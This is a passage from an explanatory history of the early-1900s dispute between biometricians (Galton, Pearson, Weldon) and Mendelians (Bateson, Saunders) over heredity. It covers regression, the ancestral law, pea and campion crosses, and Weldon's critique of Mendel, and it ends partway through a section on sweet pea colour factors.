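# The biometrician–Mendelian controversy over heredity and Fisher's 1918 reconciliation

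## What was known about heredity in 1900?

The biometrician–Mendelian controversy was a dispute in British biology, fiercest between about 1900 and 1906, over how offspring inherit their parents' traits. The biometricians measured traits such as height in large numbers of people or animals and calculated how strongly relatives resembled each other. The Mendelians, named after the monk and plant breeder Gregor Mendel, crossed individual plants and animals and counted the types among the offspring. Both methods produced numerical laws, but the two sets of laws seemed hard to reconcile. Human height varies by fine gradations, which biologists call continuous variation, while Mendel's peas were either round or wrinkled. In 1918 R. A. Fisher derived the biometricians' figures by assuming that many Mendelian units act together.

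Karl Pearson, a mathematician at University College London, led the biometricians and invented much of modern statistics in the process. W. F. R. Weldon, a zoologist and Pearson's closest ally, supplied the biological problems they worked on until his early death in 1906. Their chief opponent was William Bateson, a Cambridge zoologist who became Mendel's main champion in English and gave genetics its name. G. Udny Yule, a statistician who had worked under Pearson, argued as early as 1902 that Mendel's laws and the biometricians' laws could both hold. Fisher was a schoolboy during the worst of the quarrel and took up the problem later, after training as a mathematician at Cambridge.

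### Galton's heights

Biometry grew out of the work of Francis Galton, Charles Darwin's cousin, who offered prizes for family records to get data on human heredity. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Galton analysed the heights of 928 adult children and their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to make it comparable with a man's, then averaged the two parents' heights into a single figure, the "mid-parent". He was interested in how far each family stood above or below the population average of 68¼ inches.

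The children of tall or short parents tended to be tall or short too, but less so than their parents. On average they deviated from the population mean by two-thirds as much as their mid-parent did. In *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding*, Bernardo (2020) gives the example of a mother and father who together average 9 cm above the population mean. Their children should average 6 cm above it, though individual children scatter widely around that figure. Galton called this shift toward the mean regression, and statisticians still use the word for the line that best predicts one measurement from another.

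Galton's explanation was that a child inherits partly from its parents and partly from remoter ancestors, who taken together are about average, so that their contribution dilutes the parents' peculiarity as water dilutes wine. This cannot be the whole story. Galton also read the same table backwards, from children to parents, and found that the mid-parent of an exceptional man deviates only one-third as much as the man does. Parents do not inherit from their children. Regression turns up whenever two measurements go together imperfectly, whatever the reason. (The backward figure is smaller than two-thirds because averaging two people irons out some of their differences, so mid-parents vary less than individuals.)

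The heights also followed the normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape that Galton's generation called the law of frequency of error. Most people were close to the average, with fewer at heights further above or below it. Half of Galton's population stood within 1.7 inches of the mean. A curve of this kind appears when a measurement is the sum of many small independent contributions. Galton thought height was such a sum, made up of the lengths and thicknesses of more than a hundred body parts, from the skull to the cartilages of the ankle. But these were anatomical parts, and he had no units of heredity that could be added up in the same way.

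Correlation, which is closely related to regression, is central to most of the later argument. It measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (one predicts the other perfectly along a straight line). The correlation between fathers' and sons' heights is calculated by expressing each man's height as a deviation from his own group's average, in units of that group's typical spread (the standard deviation), then multiplying the two deviations in each pair and averaging the products. Pairs in which both men are tall or both are short raise the correlation, and mismatched pairs lower it. If fathers and sons vary equally, the correlation equals the slope of the regression line. In *Natural Inheritance* (1889), Galton reasoned that each parent contributes half of what the mid-parent does, which makes the regression on a single parent one-third.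 The parental correlation in these data was therefore also about one-third.

That value turned out to be low. According to Bernardo, Pearson later analysed a larger set of measurements and found an average correlation of 0.51 between parent and child and 0.53 between siblings. Relatives may resemble each other because they share heredity or because they share a home, and these correlations do not separate the two causes.

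### The law of ancestral heredity

Galton wanted a rule that covered the whole pedigree. In 1897 Galton, in *The average Contribution of each several Ancestor to the total Heritage*, stated it as follows. The two parents between them contribute on average one-half of a child's heritage, the four grandparents one-quarter, the eight great-grandparents one-eighth, and so on back. A single parent thus contributes 1/4, a single grandparent 1/16 and a single great-grandparent 1/64. If D₁ is the average deviation of the parents from the mean, D₂ that of the grandparents and D₃ that of the great-grandparents, the child's expected deviation is

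½D₁ + ¼D₂ + ⅛D₃ + …

and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the parents average 8 cm above the mean, the grandparents 4 cm, and everyone earlier 0. The rule predicts a child 5 cm above the mean.

Galton's support for the figure of one-half was rather weak. In an appendix to the 1886 paper, he argued that if parents deviate by a, the grandparents deviate by about a/3, the great-grandparents by a/9, and so on, for a total of 3a/2. The children deviate by only 2a/3. If every generation passes on the same fraction of its deviation, that fraction is 4/9. If the inheritance shrinks again at each transmission, the parents' fraction is 6/11. Galton noted that both are close to one-half and settled on that value.

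Galton's 1897 test used coat colour in Basset hounds, which were either "tricolour" or "lemon and white". A breeder's records gave him 817 hounds with parents of known colour. For hounds with two tricolour parents and three tricolour grandparents out of four, the ancestral weights, plus an allowance for unknown earlier generations, add up to an expected proportion of 0.83 tricolours. There were 119 such hounds, so Galton predicted 99 tricolours, and the records had 101. Over all 567 hounds with four known grandparents, the prediction was 391 and the count 387. The fit is good, though partly because Galton estimated the allowance for unknown ancestors from the same records. In hindsight, coat colour was an odd choice for testing a law of averages, because intermediate colours were very rare in these dogs, which suggests Mendelian inheritance.

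A year later, in *Mathematical Contributions to the Theory of Evolution*, Pearson gave the law its mature form, an equation that predicts a child from the average deviation of each ancestral generation. He showed that the weights given to the generations determine the correlation between any two relatives. With Galton's series of weights, the correlation should be 0.3 for parent and child, 0.15 for grandparent and grandchild, 0.4 for siblings and 0.075 for first cousins. Pearson's own reworking of Galton's height data gave 0.34 for parent and child and 0.40 for siblings, encouragingly close to these predictions. He wrote that if the law held, it might matter to biologists almost as much as gravitation had to astronomers.

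Galton had claimed that only the series ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on would satisfy the conditions a law of heredity has to meet. Pearson pointed out that a whole family of series would, and added an adjustable constant in case better data called for it. Better data gave a parental correlation of 0.51, well above the 0.3 implied by Galton's weights. Those weights therefore could not stand as a universal rule, but the biometricians kept the general form, in which each earlier generation helps to predict the offspring with geometrically falling weight.

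Galton described his law of ancestral heredity in terms of "contributions", which suggests that something passes from a great-grandparent to a child in a fixed amount. Pearson, in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, calls the law nothing but multiple regression (prediction from several measurements at once) applied to ancestry. On that reading, it is a rule for prediction, and many physical mechanisms could underlie it.

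### The trouble with blending

Most naturalists before 1900 supposed that the parents' hereditary material mixes in the child like two paints. Darwin believed something of this sort, and Charlesworth and Edwards (2018) explain in *A century of variance* why it was a serious problem for the theory of evolution. Natural selection can only work on inherited differences. If every child falls exactly halfway between its parents, and parents pair at random, each generation keeps only half the inherited variation of the one before.

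Statisticians measure variation by the variance, the average squared deviation from the mean. If the variance among parents is V and each child is the average of two unrelated parents, the variance among children is (V + V)/4, or V/2. After ten generations of such halving, less than a thousandth of the original variance is left, too little for selection to have much effect. Darwin would have needed enough new variation to replace half the total in every generation. Charlesworth and Edwards credit this objection to Fleeming Jenkin, an Edinburgh professor of engineering who reviewed the *Origin of Species* in 1867, although at least one recent rereading of the review finds that later writers read the argument into it.

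Galton's height records showed that real populations do not follow strict blending. Among children whose mid-parents were of similar height, half fell within 1.5 inches of their group's average, compared with 1.7 inches for the whole population. Under strict blending, those children would have been nearly identical in height, apart from the effects of upbringing. Galton calculated that the spread among them was just enough to replace the variation lost through averaging and regression, which is why each generation was as varied as the last. He could fairly assume random pairing, since tall people in the records married short people about as often as they married each other. But his calculation did not explain what caused the spread among siblings.

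### Mendel's peas

Mendel had published an explanation of heredity in 1866. His paper, newly translated in *Experiments on Plant Hybrids by Gregor Mendel* (Abbott and Fairbanks, 2016), describes eight years of crosses in a monastery garden in Brünn, now Brno. He tested 34 varieties of pea for two years, kept 22 that bred true, and chose seven characters that came in two clearly different forms. He left out characters whose difference was a matter of "more or less". Height was one of the seven, but unlike the heights Galton studied, it fell into two distinct groups, with one kind of plant growing to six or seven feet and the other to a foot and a half at most.

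In one of his seven experiments, Mendel crossed a round-seeded variety with a wrinkled one, and all the hybrid seeds were round. He called the round form dominant and the wrinkled form, which was hidden in the hybrids, recessive. The hybrids then fertilised themselves and produced 7,324 seeds, of which 5,474 were round and 1,850 wrinkled, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. The wrinkled form had reappeared unchanged, and Mendel found no transitional forms in any of the seven experiments.

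Pure and hybrid round seeds look alike, so Mendel next grew 565 plants from round seeds to see what they would produce. Of these, 193 gave only round seeds, while 372 gave both round and wrinkled seeds, again in a ratio of 3 to 1. About one-third of the round seeds were pure and two-thirds were hybrids, so the 3:1 ratio of round to wrinkled seeds was a 1:2:1 ratio of pure round, hybrid and pure wrinkled seeds.

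Mendel's explanation, in modern terms, is that each plant carries two copies of a factor (now called a gene) for seed shape, one from each parent. The factor has alternative forms, or alleles: A for round and a for wrinkled. A hybrid carries one of each, Aa, and geneticists call it a heterozygote. When it makes pollen or egg cells the two copies separate, so that each cell gets only one, and half the cells carry A and half carry a. This is segregation. Chance then decides which pollen meets which egg:

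| | Egg cell A | Egg cell a |
|---|---|---|
| **Pollen A** | AA, round | Aa, round |
| **Pollen a** | Aa, round | aa, wrinkled |

The four combinations are equally likely, which gives 1 AA : 2 Aa : 1 aa, and three round seeds for every wrinkled one.

In the years after 1900, people often confused dominance with segregation. Segregation is the separation of a plant's two alleles into different egg or pollen cells. Dominance concerns only what the heterozygote looks like, and geneticists measure it by how far the heterozygote departs from the midpoint between the two pure types. In Mendel's peas, dominance was complete or nearly so. A heterozygote exactly at the midpoint would have no dominance and would look like a blend, but its two alleles would still separate intact in the next generation. Segregation saves Darwin's theory from the halving of variation that blending would cause, because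 alleles pass through a hybrid unchanged and can recombine to produce the extreme types again.

Mendel tested his explanation. If it was right, plants hybrid for both seed shape and seed colour would make four kinds of egg cell in equal numbers. He fertilised such hybrids with pollen from a plant recessive for both characters, so that the pollen would not mask any trait carried by the egg cells. The cross produced 31 round yellow, 26 round green, 27 wrinkled yellow and 26 wrinkled green seeds. These nearly equal numbers fit the prediction and also showed that the two characters were inherited independently.

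In a side experiment that anticipated later work, Mendel crossed a white-flowered bean with a purple-red one. The hybrids' offspring ranged from purple-red to pale violet, and only one of the 31 plants that flowered was white, compared with about one in four in peas. Mendel suggested that the colour might depend on two or more independent factors. With two factors, white should appear once in 16 plants, and with three, once in 64, while the other combinations would produce a range of shades. In Abbott and Fairbanks' translation, Mendel calls this "a mere supposition", and the evidence from 31 half-sterile plants was too weak to establish it.

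### The rediscovery

Mendel's paper went almost unnoticed for 34 years. Then in 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, published similar results within months of each other and drew attention to it. Bateson and the botanist Edith Saunders were already running crossing experiments. Their 1902 report to the Royal Society, much of which Queen's University's *William Bateson* reprints, explained the 1:2:1 ratio to English readers and introduced terms such as "allelomorph", since shortened to allele. Bateson and Saunders thought the obscurity of Mendel's journal did not excuse the neglect, because the Brünn society exchanged publications with the Royal Society. They suspected that excitement over natural selection had drawn naturalists away from breeding experiments.

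Weldon was less impressed. He was the first to remark on how closely Mendel's counts matched the theory, though Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019) find in *Mendel's pea crosses* that the overall fit is about what chance would produce. Bateson and Saunders thought the most pressing question in the study of heredity was now how far Mendel's law applied, and to which traits.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
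| 1889 | Galton publishes *Natural Inheritance* |
| 1894 | Bateson publishes a large catalogue of discontinuous variations |
| 1897 | Galton tests the law of ancestral heredity on Basset hounds |
| 1898 | Pearson restates the law as a regression equation |
| 1900 | De Vries, Correns and Tschermak rediscover Mendel's results |
| 1901 | Pearson, Weldon and Galton found the journal *Biometrika* |
| 1902 | Bateson and Saunders report their crosses; Weldon criticises Mendel's peas; Yule argues that the two sets of laws are compatible |
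| 1903 | Pearson and Alice Lee publish family measurements with parental correlations near 0.5 |
| 1904 | Pearson works out the correlations that one Mendelian model would produce |
| 1906 | Weldon dies |
| 1918 | Fisher derives the correlations between relatives from many Mendelian factors |

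## Why did Pearson and Weldon study inheritance as continuous variation?

Pearson and Weldon became interested in heredity through Darwin's theory of natural selection. To find out whether natural selection is changing a wild population, a biologist needs to know how much its members vary, which of them die young, and how closely offspring resemble their parents. This requires measuring large numbers of animals. The opening editorial of *Biometrika* (1901), the biometricians' new journal, argued that "the problem of evolution is a problem in statistics".

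Pearson and Weldon thought evolution had to be studied statistically whether variation was continuous or discontinuous. An animal with a useful new trait has no effect on its species until its descendants are common, and by then the trait's frequency can be counted. Their case for statistics was therefore compatible with Mendel's factors. They preferred continuous variation for other reasons. Most of the traits they measured varied by fine gradations, and they followed Darwin in believing that selection builds new species out of small differences.

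### Weldon's crabs

Weldon's first statistical paper, in 1890, was about shrimps. As Pence (2011) explains in *Describing our Whole Experience*, Weldon collected them from three places and compared his measurements with normal curves that Galton supplied. The averages and spreads differed from place to place, but the traits followed the normal curve in all three. Weldon concluded that selection could change a trait's average and spread while leaving its distribution normal. If so, a biologist could look for selection by tracking those two numbers. Weldon's wife Florence, a Cambridge graduate, helped to collect and measure the animals and did the computing, according to Davis (2022) in *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics*.

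In 1895 Weldon tried to detect selection in the shore crab. He measured frontal breadth, the width across the front of the shell, to test whether crabs of some shapes died at a higher rate than others. A crab's proportions change as it grows, so he had to estimate the normal course of growth before he could compare young crabs with old ones. He also left out injured and malformed animals. Any remaining shortage of certain shapes among the older crabs would then suggest that more crabs of those shapes had died. Weldon suspected that cloudy water was killing them.

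The growth estimate was the weak point. In a letter to *Nature* in 1896, Pearson called it very improbable that Weldon had found the true growth curve. The zoologist E. Ray Lankester objected that a particular frontal breadth might merely accompany whatever was really keeping the crabs alive. Weldon first replied with David Hume's definition of cause, on which one thing causes another if the two regularly occur together, but this does little to meet Lankester's objection. Weldon gave a better answer with experiments in 1897 and 1898, when he studied how silt in the water affected the crabs and concluded that a narrow front helps a crab filter water.

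That gave a reason for the death rates to differ, but it did not show that crabs inherit their frontal breadth. Selection on a trait cannot change a species unless the trait is inherited. To show inheritance, the biometricians needed measurements of parents and offspring, and their best data were on humans.

### A thousand families

Galton had only height to work with, and Pearson found the resulting correlations irregular, so he wanted a larger set of data. In the 1890s he and Weldon drew up printed instructions, and over four or five years volunteers, many of them college students, measured their own families and others they knew. Pearson described the procedure in the second volume of *Biometrika* in 1903.

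Each family had to include both parents and at least one child aged 18 or over, with a limit of two sons and two daughters. Volunteers were instructed to choose the eldest, not the tallest, if more were available. They measured height, the span of the outstretched arms, and the left forearm from the elbow to the tip of the middle finger, all to the nearest quarter of an inch. To measure height, they pressed a book onto the person's head against a wall.

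Some of this was a compromise. Pearson knew that people may go on growing until 25, but a higher minimum age would have excluded too many families. He also felt unable to insist that middle-aged people take off their boots, so he subtracted an inch from the heights of the few who had kept them on. About 1,100 completed cards came back. Alice Lee, Pearson's colleague at University College London, spent her spare time for nearly two years turning them into about 78 tables.

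The average measurement of the children rose with that of the parents along very nearly a straight line. For 1,078 pairs of fathers and sons, the line for height in inches was

son = 33.73 + 0.516 × father

A father of 72 inches would on average have a son of 70.9 inches, and a father of 64 inches a son of 66.8.

In *On the Laws of Inheritance in Man* (1903), Pearson reported father–son correlations of 0.51 for height, 0.45 for span and 0.42 for forearm. The average across the three traits was between 0.45 and 0.46 for every pairing of father or mother with son or daughter. He concluded that neither parent has the stronger influence and that the sex of the child makes no difference.

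These figures were well above Galton's one-third and much closer to the values Pearson already had for human eye colour and for coat colour in horses and dogs. This similarity was the strongest evidence for a general law. The correlations between parent and child were a little below or around 0.5 across species, and even for eye colour, which does not usually blend as height seems to. Pearson could reasonably hope that one equation would cover them all, whatever the mechanism of inheritance turned out to be.

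The data were good for their time but had some problems. Height gave a higher correlation than the forearm, and Pearson suggested that this was because complex traits are inherited more strongly than simple ones. Measurement error is a simpler explanation, since random errors lower a correlation and he admitted that the forearm was harder to measure. Husbands and wives also resembled each other, with a correlation of 0.28 for height, which Pearson said he would have thought "hardly conceivable". Assortative mating, in which partners are more alike than chance would make them, can raise the correlation between parent and child, since a tall father's children will tend to have a tall mother too.

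The volunteers came mostly from the middle classes, and some of the recorded fathers may not have been the biological fathers. *A look at the inheritance of height using regression toward the mean* (Clemons, 2000) reanalysed the heights with an allowance for misidentified fathers and found them consistent with equal contributions from both parents.

A correlation near 0.5 is weak evidence for any particular theory, because many mechanisms in which each parent supplies half of a child's heredity would produce roughly that value. These include Mendelian mechanisms, as Pearson began to work out in 1904.

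### Laws without mechanisms

Pearson thought his law could be complete without a mechanism. In *The Grammar of Science*, his 1892 book on scientific method, he argued that a scientific law is a brief formula that sums up a wide range of observations. In his view, a law describes the order in which things happen, not why they happen in that order, and its purpose is "economy of thought". By this standard, an equation that predicted children from their ancestors would be as good a law as biology could have. In 1896, Pearson complained that "almost metaphysical speculation" about the causes of heredity had replaced careful data collection. He was referring to the many theories of invisible hereditary particles that biologists had proposed since Darwin with little direct evidence.

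Pence argues that Weldon used the same statistics as Pearson for a different reason, though historians have usually assumed that he shared Pearson's views. Pearson wanted to simplify a mass of data, while Weldon wanted to avoid simplifying it too far. In a lecture published in 1906, Weldon pointed out that a physicist who gets slightly different results from repeated measurements can usually treat the differences as errors and take the average. He argued that a biologist should instead report the whole distribution of, for example, Englishmen's heights, because an average discards the fact that Englishmen differ.

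The evidence for this contrast is fairly thin, because Weldon seldom wrote about method and the 1906 lecture came after years of quarrelling with Bateson. But it fits his search for the physical reason why narrow-fronted crabs survived, which a strict follower of *The Grammar of Science* might not have bothered to look for. It also helps explain what he disliked in Mendel, since sorting seeds into "round" and "wrinkled" discards the variation within each class, much as averaging does.

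### Weldon's peas

Weldon took Mendel's paper seriously. In The Scientist's *Mendel in the Hot Seat, 1902*, historian of science Gregory Radick calls the work "very exciting" and says that it potentially held the key to a quantitative science of inheritance. In his 1902 paper in *Biometrika*, Weldon checked Mendel's seven 3:1 ratios and put the odds at about 16 to 1 that a repetition would fit the theory less well. He accepted the results but doubted that they held for peas in general, let alone for other species.

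Weldon collected seeds of about twenty commercial pea varieties. He thought words such as "green" and "yellow" were too vague, so he picked out 18 peas, removed their skins and arranged them in six groups from deep green to orange-yellow. He offered to send a matching set to any naturalist who wrote to him.

He paid most attention to a variety called Telegraph and its descendants. A breeder named Culverwell had introduced Telegraph in 1876 from a single cross-fertilised flower, and the seed firm Carter and Co. had then selected several new varieties from it, including Telephone. Peas normally fertilise themselves. On Mendel's theory, each generation of self-fertilisation halves the proportion of hybrids, so that after 25 generations only about one plant in 33 million should still bear both kinds of seed. The stock should by then consist of pure green and pure yellow plants, with no seeds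 in between. Weldon's counts for samples from Carter and Co. were as follows:

| Seed colour | Telegraph | Telephone |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (deep green) | 354 | 191 |
| Group 2 | 95 | 289 |
| Group 3 | 47 | 195 |
| Group 4 | 10 | 59 |
| Group 5 | 4 | 38 |
| Group 6 (orange-yellow) | 2 | 38 |
| Piebald | 64 | 133 |
| Total | 576 | 943 |

In Telephone peas, intermediate shades were more common than either extreme. Shape also varied by degrees. Weldon sorted 500 Telegraph peas into four groups, from perfectly smooth to clearly wrinkled, and counted 242, 228, 28 and 2.

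He also gathered exceptions to dominance from other people's crosses. Tschermak, one of Mendel's rediscoverers, had crossed yellow and green peas and obtained between 300 and 400 hybrid seeds, about 40 of which were not distinctly yellow. The exceptions were concentrated in certain varieties. When Tschermak used Telephone pollen on a yellow pea called Pois d'Auvergne, 8 of the 27 seeds had green patches. Exceptions also appeared in other species. Correns crossed hairy with smooth-leaved stocks (a garden flower) and got 111 hairy hybrids, whereas an earlier breeder had found that half of his were smooth.

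Weldon attributed the differing results of pea crosses to ancestry. Mendel's results on seed colour came from 58 crosses on only ten plants, which may have belonged to just two varieties, so Weldon thought it unsafe to conclude that any yellow pea crossed with any green pea would give the same result. Similarly, he argued, by choosing couples from suitable families one could probably "prove" that dark eyes are dominant over light ones, or the reverse, but neither rule would hold for couples in general. Growing conditions may also have mattered. Culverwell had reported that peas from a single lot gave a much lighter crop when he sowed them in January.

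### Bateson's reply

Bateson (1902) replied to Weldon's 27-page paper in *Mendel's Principles of Heredity* with a defence of more than a hundred pages, printed together with a translation of Mendel. He wrote that he had read the criticism with "a regret approaching to indignation", and was afraid that it would put young researchers off the subject.

Bateson mainly argued that Weldon had made too much of dominance. He thought the essential principle was segregation, which he called the purity of the germ cells and which does not depend on dominance. Bateson was right, and some of Weldon's own examples support him, because the alleles separated in them even though dominance failed. In an old experiment by Alexander Seton, four hybrid seeds from a green and a white pea looked like ordinary seeds of the green parent, contrary to Mendel's rule. But the plants that grew from them bore green and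 white seeds in the same pods. Tschermak sowed an exceptional green seed that he took for a hybrid, and it produced a plant with fifteen yellow seeds and three green ones.

Bateson then went through Weldon's exceptions one by one and claimed that checking the original records was enough to dismiss almost all of them. This is fair for some of the older cases. Karl Friedrich von Gärtner had described greenish hybrid seeds in 1849, but the green tinge disappeared from some of them as they dried. Weldon himself noted that Correns doubted that the half-smooth stocks had all been properly cross-fertilised. Tschermak's peas are harder to dismiss, since he was a careful observer who had set out to study exactly this question. They are good evidence that dominance can be incomplete and can vary between varieties.

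The most awkward case for Mendel's theory came from another breeder, Wilhelm Rimpau, who had grown wrinkled seeds from the second generation of a cross and obtained both round and wrinkled offspring, although recessives should breed true. Weldon conceded that segregation might still have occurred if wrinkled was not fully recessive in that cross, because some of the wrinkled seeds would then have been heterozygotes.

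Bateson also doubted seed colour as evidence. He had sown yellow seeds from green varieties. In two varieties the yellow seeds failed to germinate, although nearly all the green seeds from one of the two grew well. He concluded that the yellow colour was almost certainly damage from exposure after ripening. But in a third variety the yellow seeds grew as well as the green, and Weldon had counted none of these three varieties. Such damage is a plausible explanation for the yellow seeds in Telegraph and Telephone, but Bateson had not shown that it was the cause.

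The piebald seeds are more informative, because many of them had one yellow seed-leaf and one green one. Both seed-leaves grow from the same fertilised egg, so a difference in inherited factors can hardly explain the contrast, which must have arisen during growth or ripening. This supports Bateson, because it makes colour an unreliable guide to what a seed has inherited, but it also shows that Weldon was right that the same inheritance does not always produce the same visible trait.

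Weldon's figure of one plant in 33 million is weaker evidence against Mendel than it looks, because it assumes strict self-fertilisation and a single factor for each trait. If several factors affect the shade of a pea, 25 generations of self-fertilisation will produce many pure lines of slightly different shades, and a commercial stock could contain a mixture of them. Settling the matter would have required sowing the intermediate seeds one at a time and recording what each produced, but Weldon had only sorted them. Bateson complained in his preface that heredity gives "loose and deceptive answers to any but specific questions", which is a hard criticism to answer in the case of the Telegraph counts.

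Bateson separated two claims about ancestry that Weldon had treated as one. The first is that ancestry affects dominance. Weldon had a point here because, in modern terms, a plant's other genes can change how a heterozygote looks. The second is that ancestry affects what the germ cells carry, and Mendel's experiments are strong evidence against it. Green seeds from his hybrid plants had yellow-seeded ancestors on one side. If every ancestor made a difference, some of the green seeds' descendants should have borne yellow seeds, but they bore only green ones for as long as Mendel continued the experiment.

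Weldon and Bateson's other disagreements matter less. Weldon had quoted the pea breeder Thomas Laxton, whose experience seemed to differ from Mendel's, and Bateson disputed his use of the quotations. Laxton's short summary of many years' crossing is too general to test a ratio anyway. Bateson also discussed inheritance that did not follow Mendel's rules, and he left open whether germ cells are always absolutely pure. So when Weldon attacked the "universal validity" of Mendel's laws, he was attacking a stronger claim than the one Bateson most needed to defend.

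Bateson won the argument over segregation, and Pearson eventually conceded part of it. In his 1909 *Note on the Skin-Colour of the Crosses Between Negro and White*, Pearson acknowledged Mendel's great service in drawing attention to segregation, but maintained that it was not universal and was often incomplete.

### Weldon's unfinished theory

In his last years, Weldon looked for exceptions to Mendel's laws, but he also did breeding experiments with mice and began a book, *Theory of Inheritance*, in which he tried to explain both the statistics of populations and the results of crosses. He returned to Galton's idea that a germ cell contains many hereditary elements, some of which show in the body (Galton called these patent) while others remain hidden (latent). On such a theory, yellow need not dominate green in every pea. The colour could depend on the rest of the plant's inheritance and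 on how it grew, and Mendel's ratios could result from particular conditions.

Davis reports that some historians see the manuscript as perhaps the first attempt to reconcile biometry with Mendelism. It would have combined the best point in the 1902 paper, that dominance varies, with an account of what the germ cells contain, which the paper lacked. Weldon never finished it, though for months he refused to take a break, saying "I really want a holiday, but I cannot leave this thing ...". Pearson persuaded him to go away for Easter in 1906, and Weldon caught a chest infection that turned into pneumonia. He died at 46, leaving six draft chapters that he had never exposed to criticism or to an independent experimental test.

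## Why did Bateson argue for discrete factors?

Several years before he read Mendel, Bateson wanted to know how new species arise and already believed that evolution goes by jumps. In *Materials for the Study of Variation* (1894), he noted that related species often live close together without any intermediate forms. Darwin's followers explained the differences between such species as adaptations to different conditions, but Bateson pointed out that temperature, altitude and the depth or saltiness of water mostly change gradually. If selection fitted living things to these conditions by small steps, he argued, species should grade into one another too. Because they do not, he concluded that the gaps must come from variation itself, and that offspring must sometimes differ from their parents by a jump.

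Most of the book is a catalogue of 886 cases, many of them complete and well formed, such as hands with an extra finger and insects with a foot in place of an antenna. The catalogue made it plausible that a large change can appear all at once. But the gaps between species don't show that species arose this way, because gradual evolution also leaves gaps if the intermediates die out or if two populations stop interbreeding and diverge. Bateson also could not show that any of his abnormal specimens had founded a species.

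Weldon reviewed the book for *Nature*. Davis describes the review as mostly favourable, but Weldon criticised the idea of evolution by jumps and wished that Bateson had formed his opinions as carefully as he had collected his facts. A year later, he and Bateson argued in the same journal over whether garden flowers had changed gradually or through sudden "sports", and the dispute ended their friendship.

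Bateson still had little evidence about inheritance. A jump could matter to evolution only if it survived crossing with ordinary plants or animals instead of blending away, and an experimenter could test whether it did.

### Campions, thorn-apples and hens

Bateson and Saunders (1902), in *Reports to the Evolution Committee*, described experiments they had begun in 1897. They wanted to find out which variations are continuous and which discontinuous, and planned to test each character separately by crossing.

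Saunders carried out the plant experiments. Wild campions have hairy leaves, but de Vries had found a smooth variety, and she crossed the two. The hybrids were all hairy. Crossed with each other, they produced 408 hairy plants and about a third as many smooth ones, a ratio of 3.2 to 1. Her other campion crosses also came out as Mendel's theory predicts:

| Cross | Prediction | Hairy | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
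| Hairy × smooth | All hairy | 1,006 | 0 |
| Hybrid × smooth | Equal numbers | 447 | 433 |
| Hybrid × hairy | All hairy | 41 | 0 |
| Smooth offspring of hybrids × each other | All smooth | 0 | 51 |

The 51 smooth plants in the last row are the same kind of evidence for segregation as Mendel's green peas. Two of each plant's four grandparents were hairy hybrids. Under Galton's law, those two would contribute an eighth of the plant's heritage, yet hairiness had disappeared from the line. Bateson and Saunders called segregation, or the purity of the germ cells, "the central fact proved by Mendel's work".

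Other campion characters were less clear-cut. When Saunders crossed red-flowered with white-flowered plants, the offspring's flowers ranged from deep red to the palest pink, and she tabulated only the plants' hairiness.

Saunders followed two characters at once in the thorn-apple, *Datura*. Violet flowers are dominant over white, and prickly fruits over smooth. If the two factors separate independently, three-quarters of the hybrids' offspring should be violet and three-quarters of those should also be prickly, so 9/16 should be both. The full prediction is 9 violet prickly : 3 violet smooth : 3 white prickly : 1 white smooth. All four types appeared in every set of crosses, though white smooth plants were scarcer than predicted. Many seedlings died before fruiting, so these counts are a rather loose test.

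Saunders got sharper evidence by breeding from single plants, as Mendel had done with his round peas. She picked eight plants at random from the second generation, and three of them had violet flowers and prickly fruits. She fertilised each of the three with its own pollen. One had 17 prickly and 6 smooth offspring, all violet. Another had 32 violet and 7 white offspring, all prickly. The offspring of the third varied in both colour and fruit. Although the three plants looked alike, each result fits one of the four combinations of alleles that such a plant can carry.

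Bateson and Saunders added up the poultry results for five pairs of characters, including comb shape, extra toes and down colour. They counted 1,622 cases of the dominant form and 509 of the recessive, again about 3.2 to 1. But one set of crosses in that total gave 273 rose combs to 65 single ones, which is further from 3:1 than chance would usually produce, and they suspected that some such departures were not accidental.

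One exception to dominance turned out to support segregation. The extra toe of Dorking fowl was usually dominant in crosses, but a crossbred cockerel with ordinary feet, mated to ordinary-footed Leghorn hens, fathered 78 chicks with an extra toe and 78 without. He must have carried the allele for extra toes without showing it.

Results from garden stocks were harder to explain. Most crosses between downy and smooth-leaved stocks gave downy hybrids, but some gave a mixture, and in one experiment all 72 offspring were smooth. Bateson and Saunders left this unexplained. In the discussion that Queen's University reprints, they admitted a weakness in their argument that germ cells are pure. If a ratio departs from 3:1, the hybrid may be making unequal numbers of the two kinds of germ cell, or some of its germ cells may be mixed, and counting the offspring cannot show which.

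### Old puzzles

Mendelism also appealed to Bateson because it explained results that had baffled breeders for years. Nobody had managed to fix the blue-grey colour of Andalusian fowl, since some chicks always came out too dark or too light. Bateson and Saunders suggested that the blue-grey birds are heterozygotes, which cannot breed true however long a breeder selects them. Beardless wheats kept producing a few bearded plants, which would happen if the bearded form were recessive and carried unseen by heterozygotes. Mendelism could also account for a pattern in alkaptonuria, a rare human condition that makes urine turn black. The parents in several affected families were first cousins, who are more likely than other couples to carry the same rare recessive allele.

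Bateson and Saunders also reinterpreted one of Darwin's own experiments. Darwin had crossed ordinary snapdragons with a variety that has symmetrical flowers. The hybrids all looked ordinary, but their offspring included 88 ordinary plants, 37 symmetrical ones and 2 intermediates. Darwin explained this by two opposed "tendencies", one of which gained strength by skipping a generation. *Experimental studies in the physiology of heredity* (Pioneers of Mendelian Inheritance in Animals), a modern commentary on the 1902 report, finds that 88 to 37 does not differ significantly from 3:1. It also confirms the guess about Andalusian fowl.

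In 1894 Bateson had looked for discontinuity in the visible forms of animals and plants, but in 1902 he and Saunders placed it in the germ cells. They remarked that several pairs of factors might make even human stature look continuous. Bateson kept arguing that evolution proceeds by jumps, although Mendel's work now gave that view less support, because a discrete factor need not have a large effect.

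### Two factors for one trait

Some crosses gave results that did not resemble the 3:1 ratio. At the seed firm Sutton and Sons, Bateson and Saunders saw the offspring of a maroon sweet pea crossed with a white one. The hybrids were all purple with blue wings. The hybrids' offspring were white, purple, red, magenta, or magenta flaked with white, and maroon did not reappear. Yet the red and magenta plants bred true at once, which suggested an underlying order. Bateson and Saunders guessed that the maroon colour came from a compound factor, which broke up when the hybrids made their germ cells.

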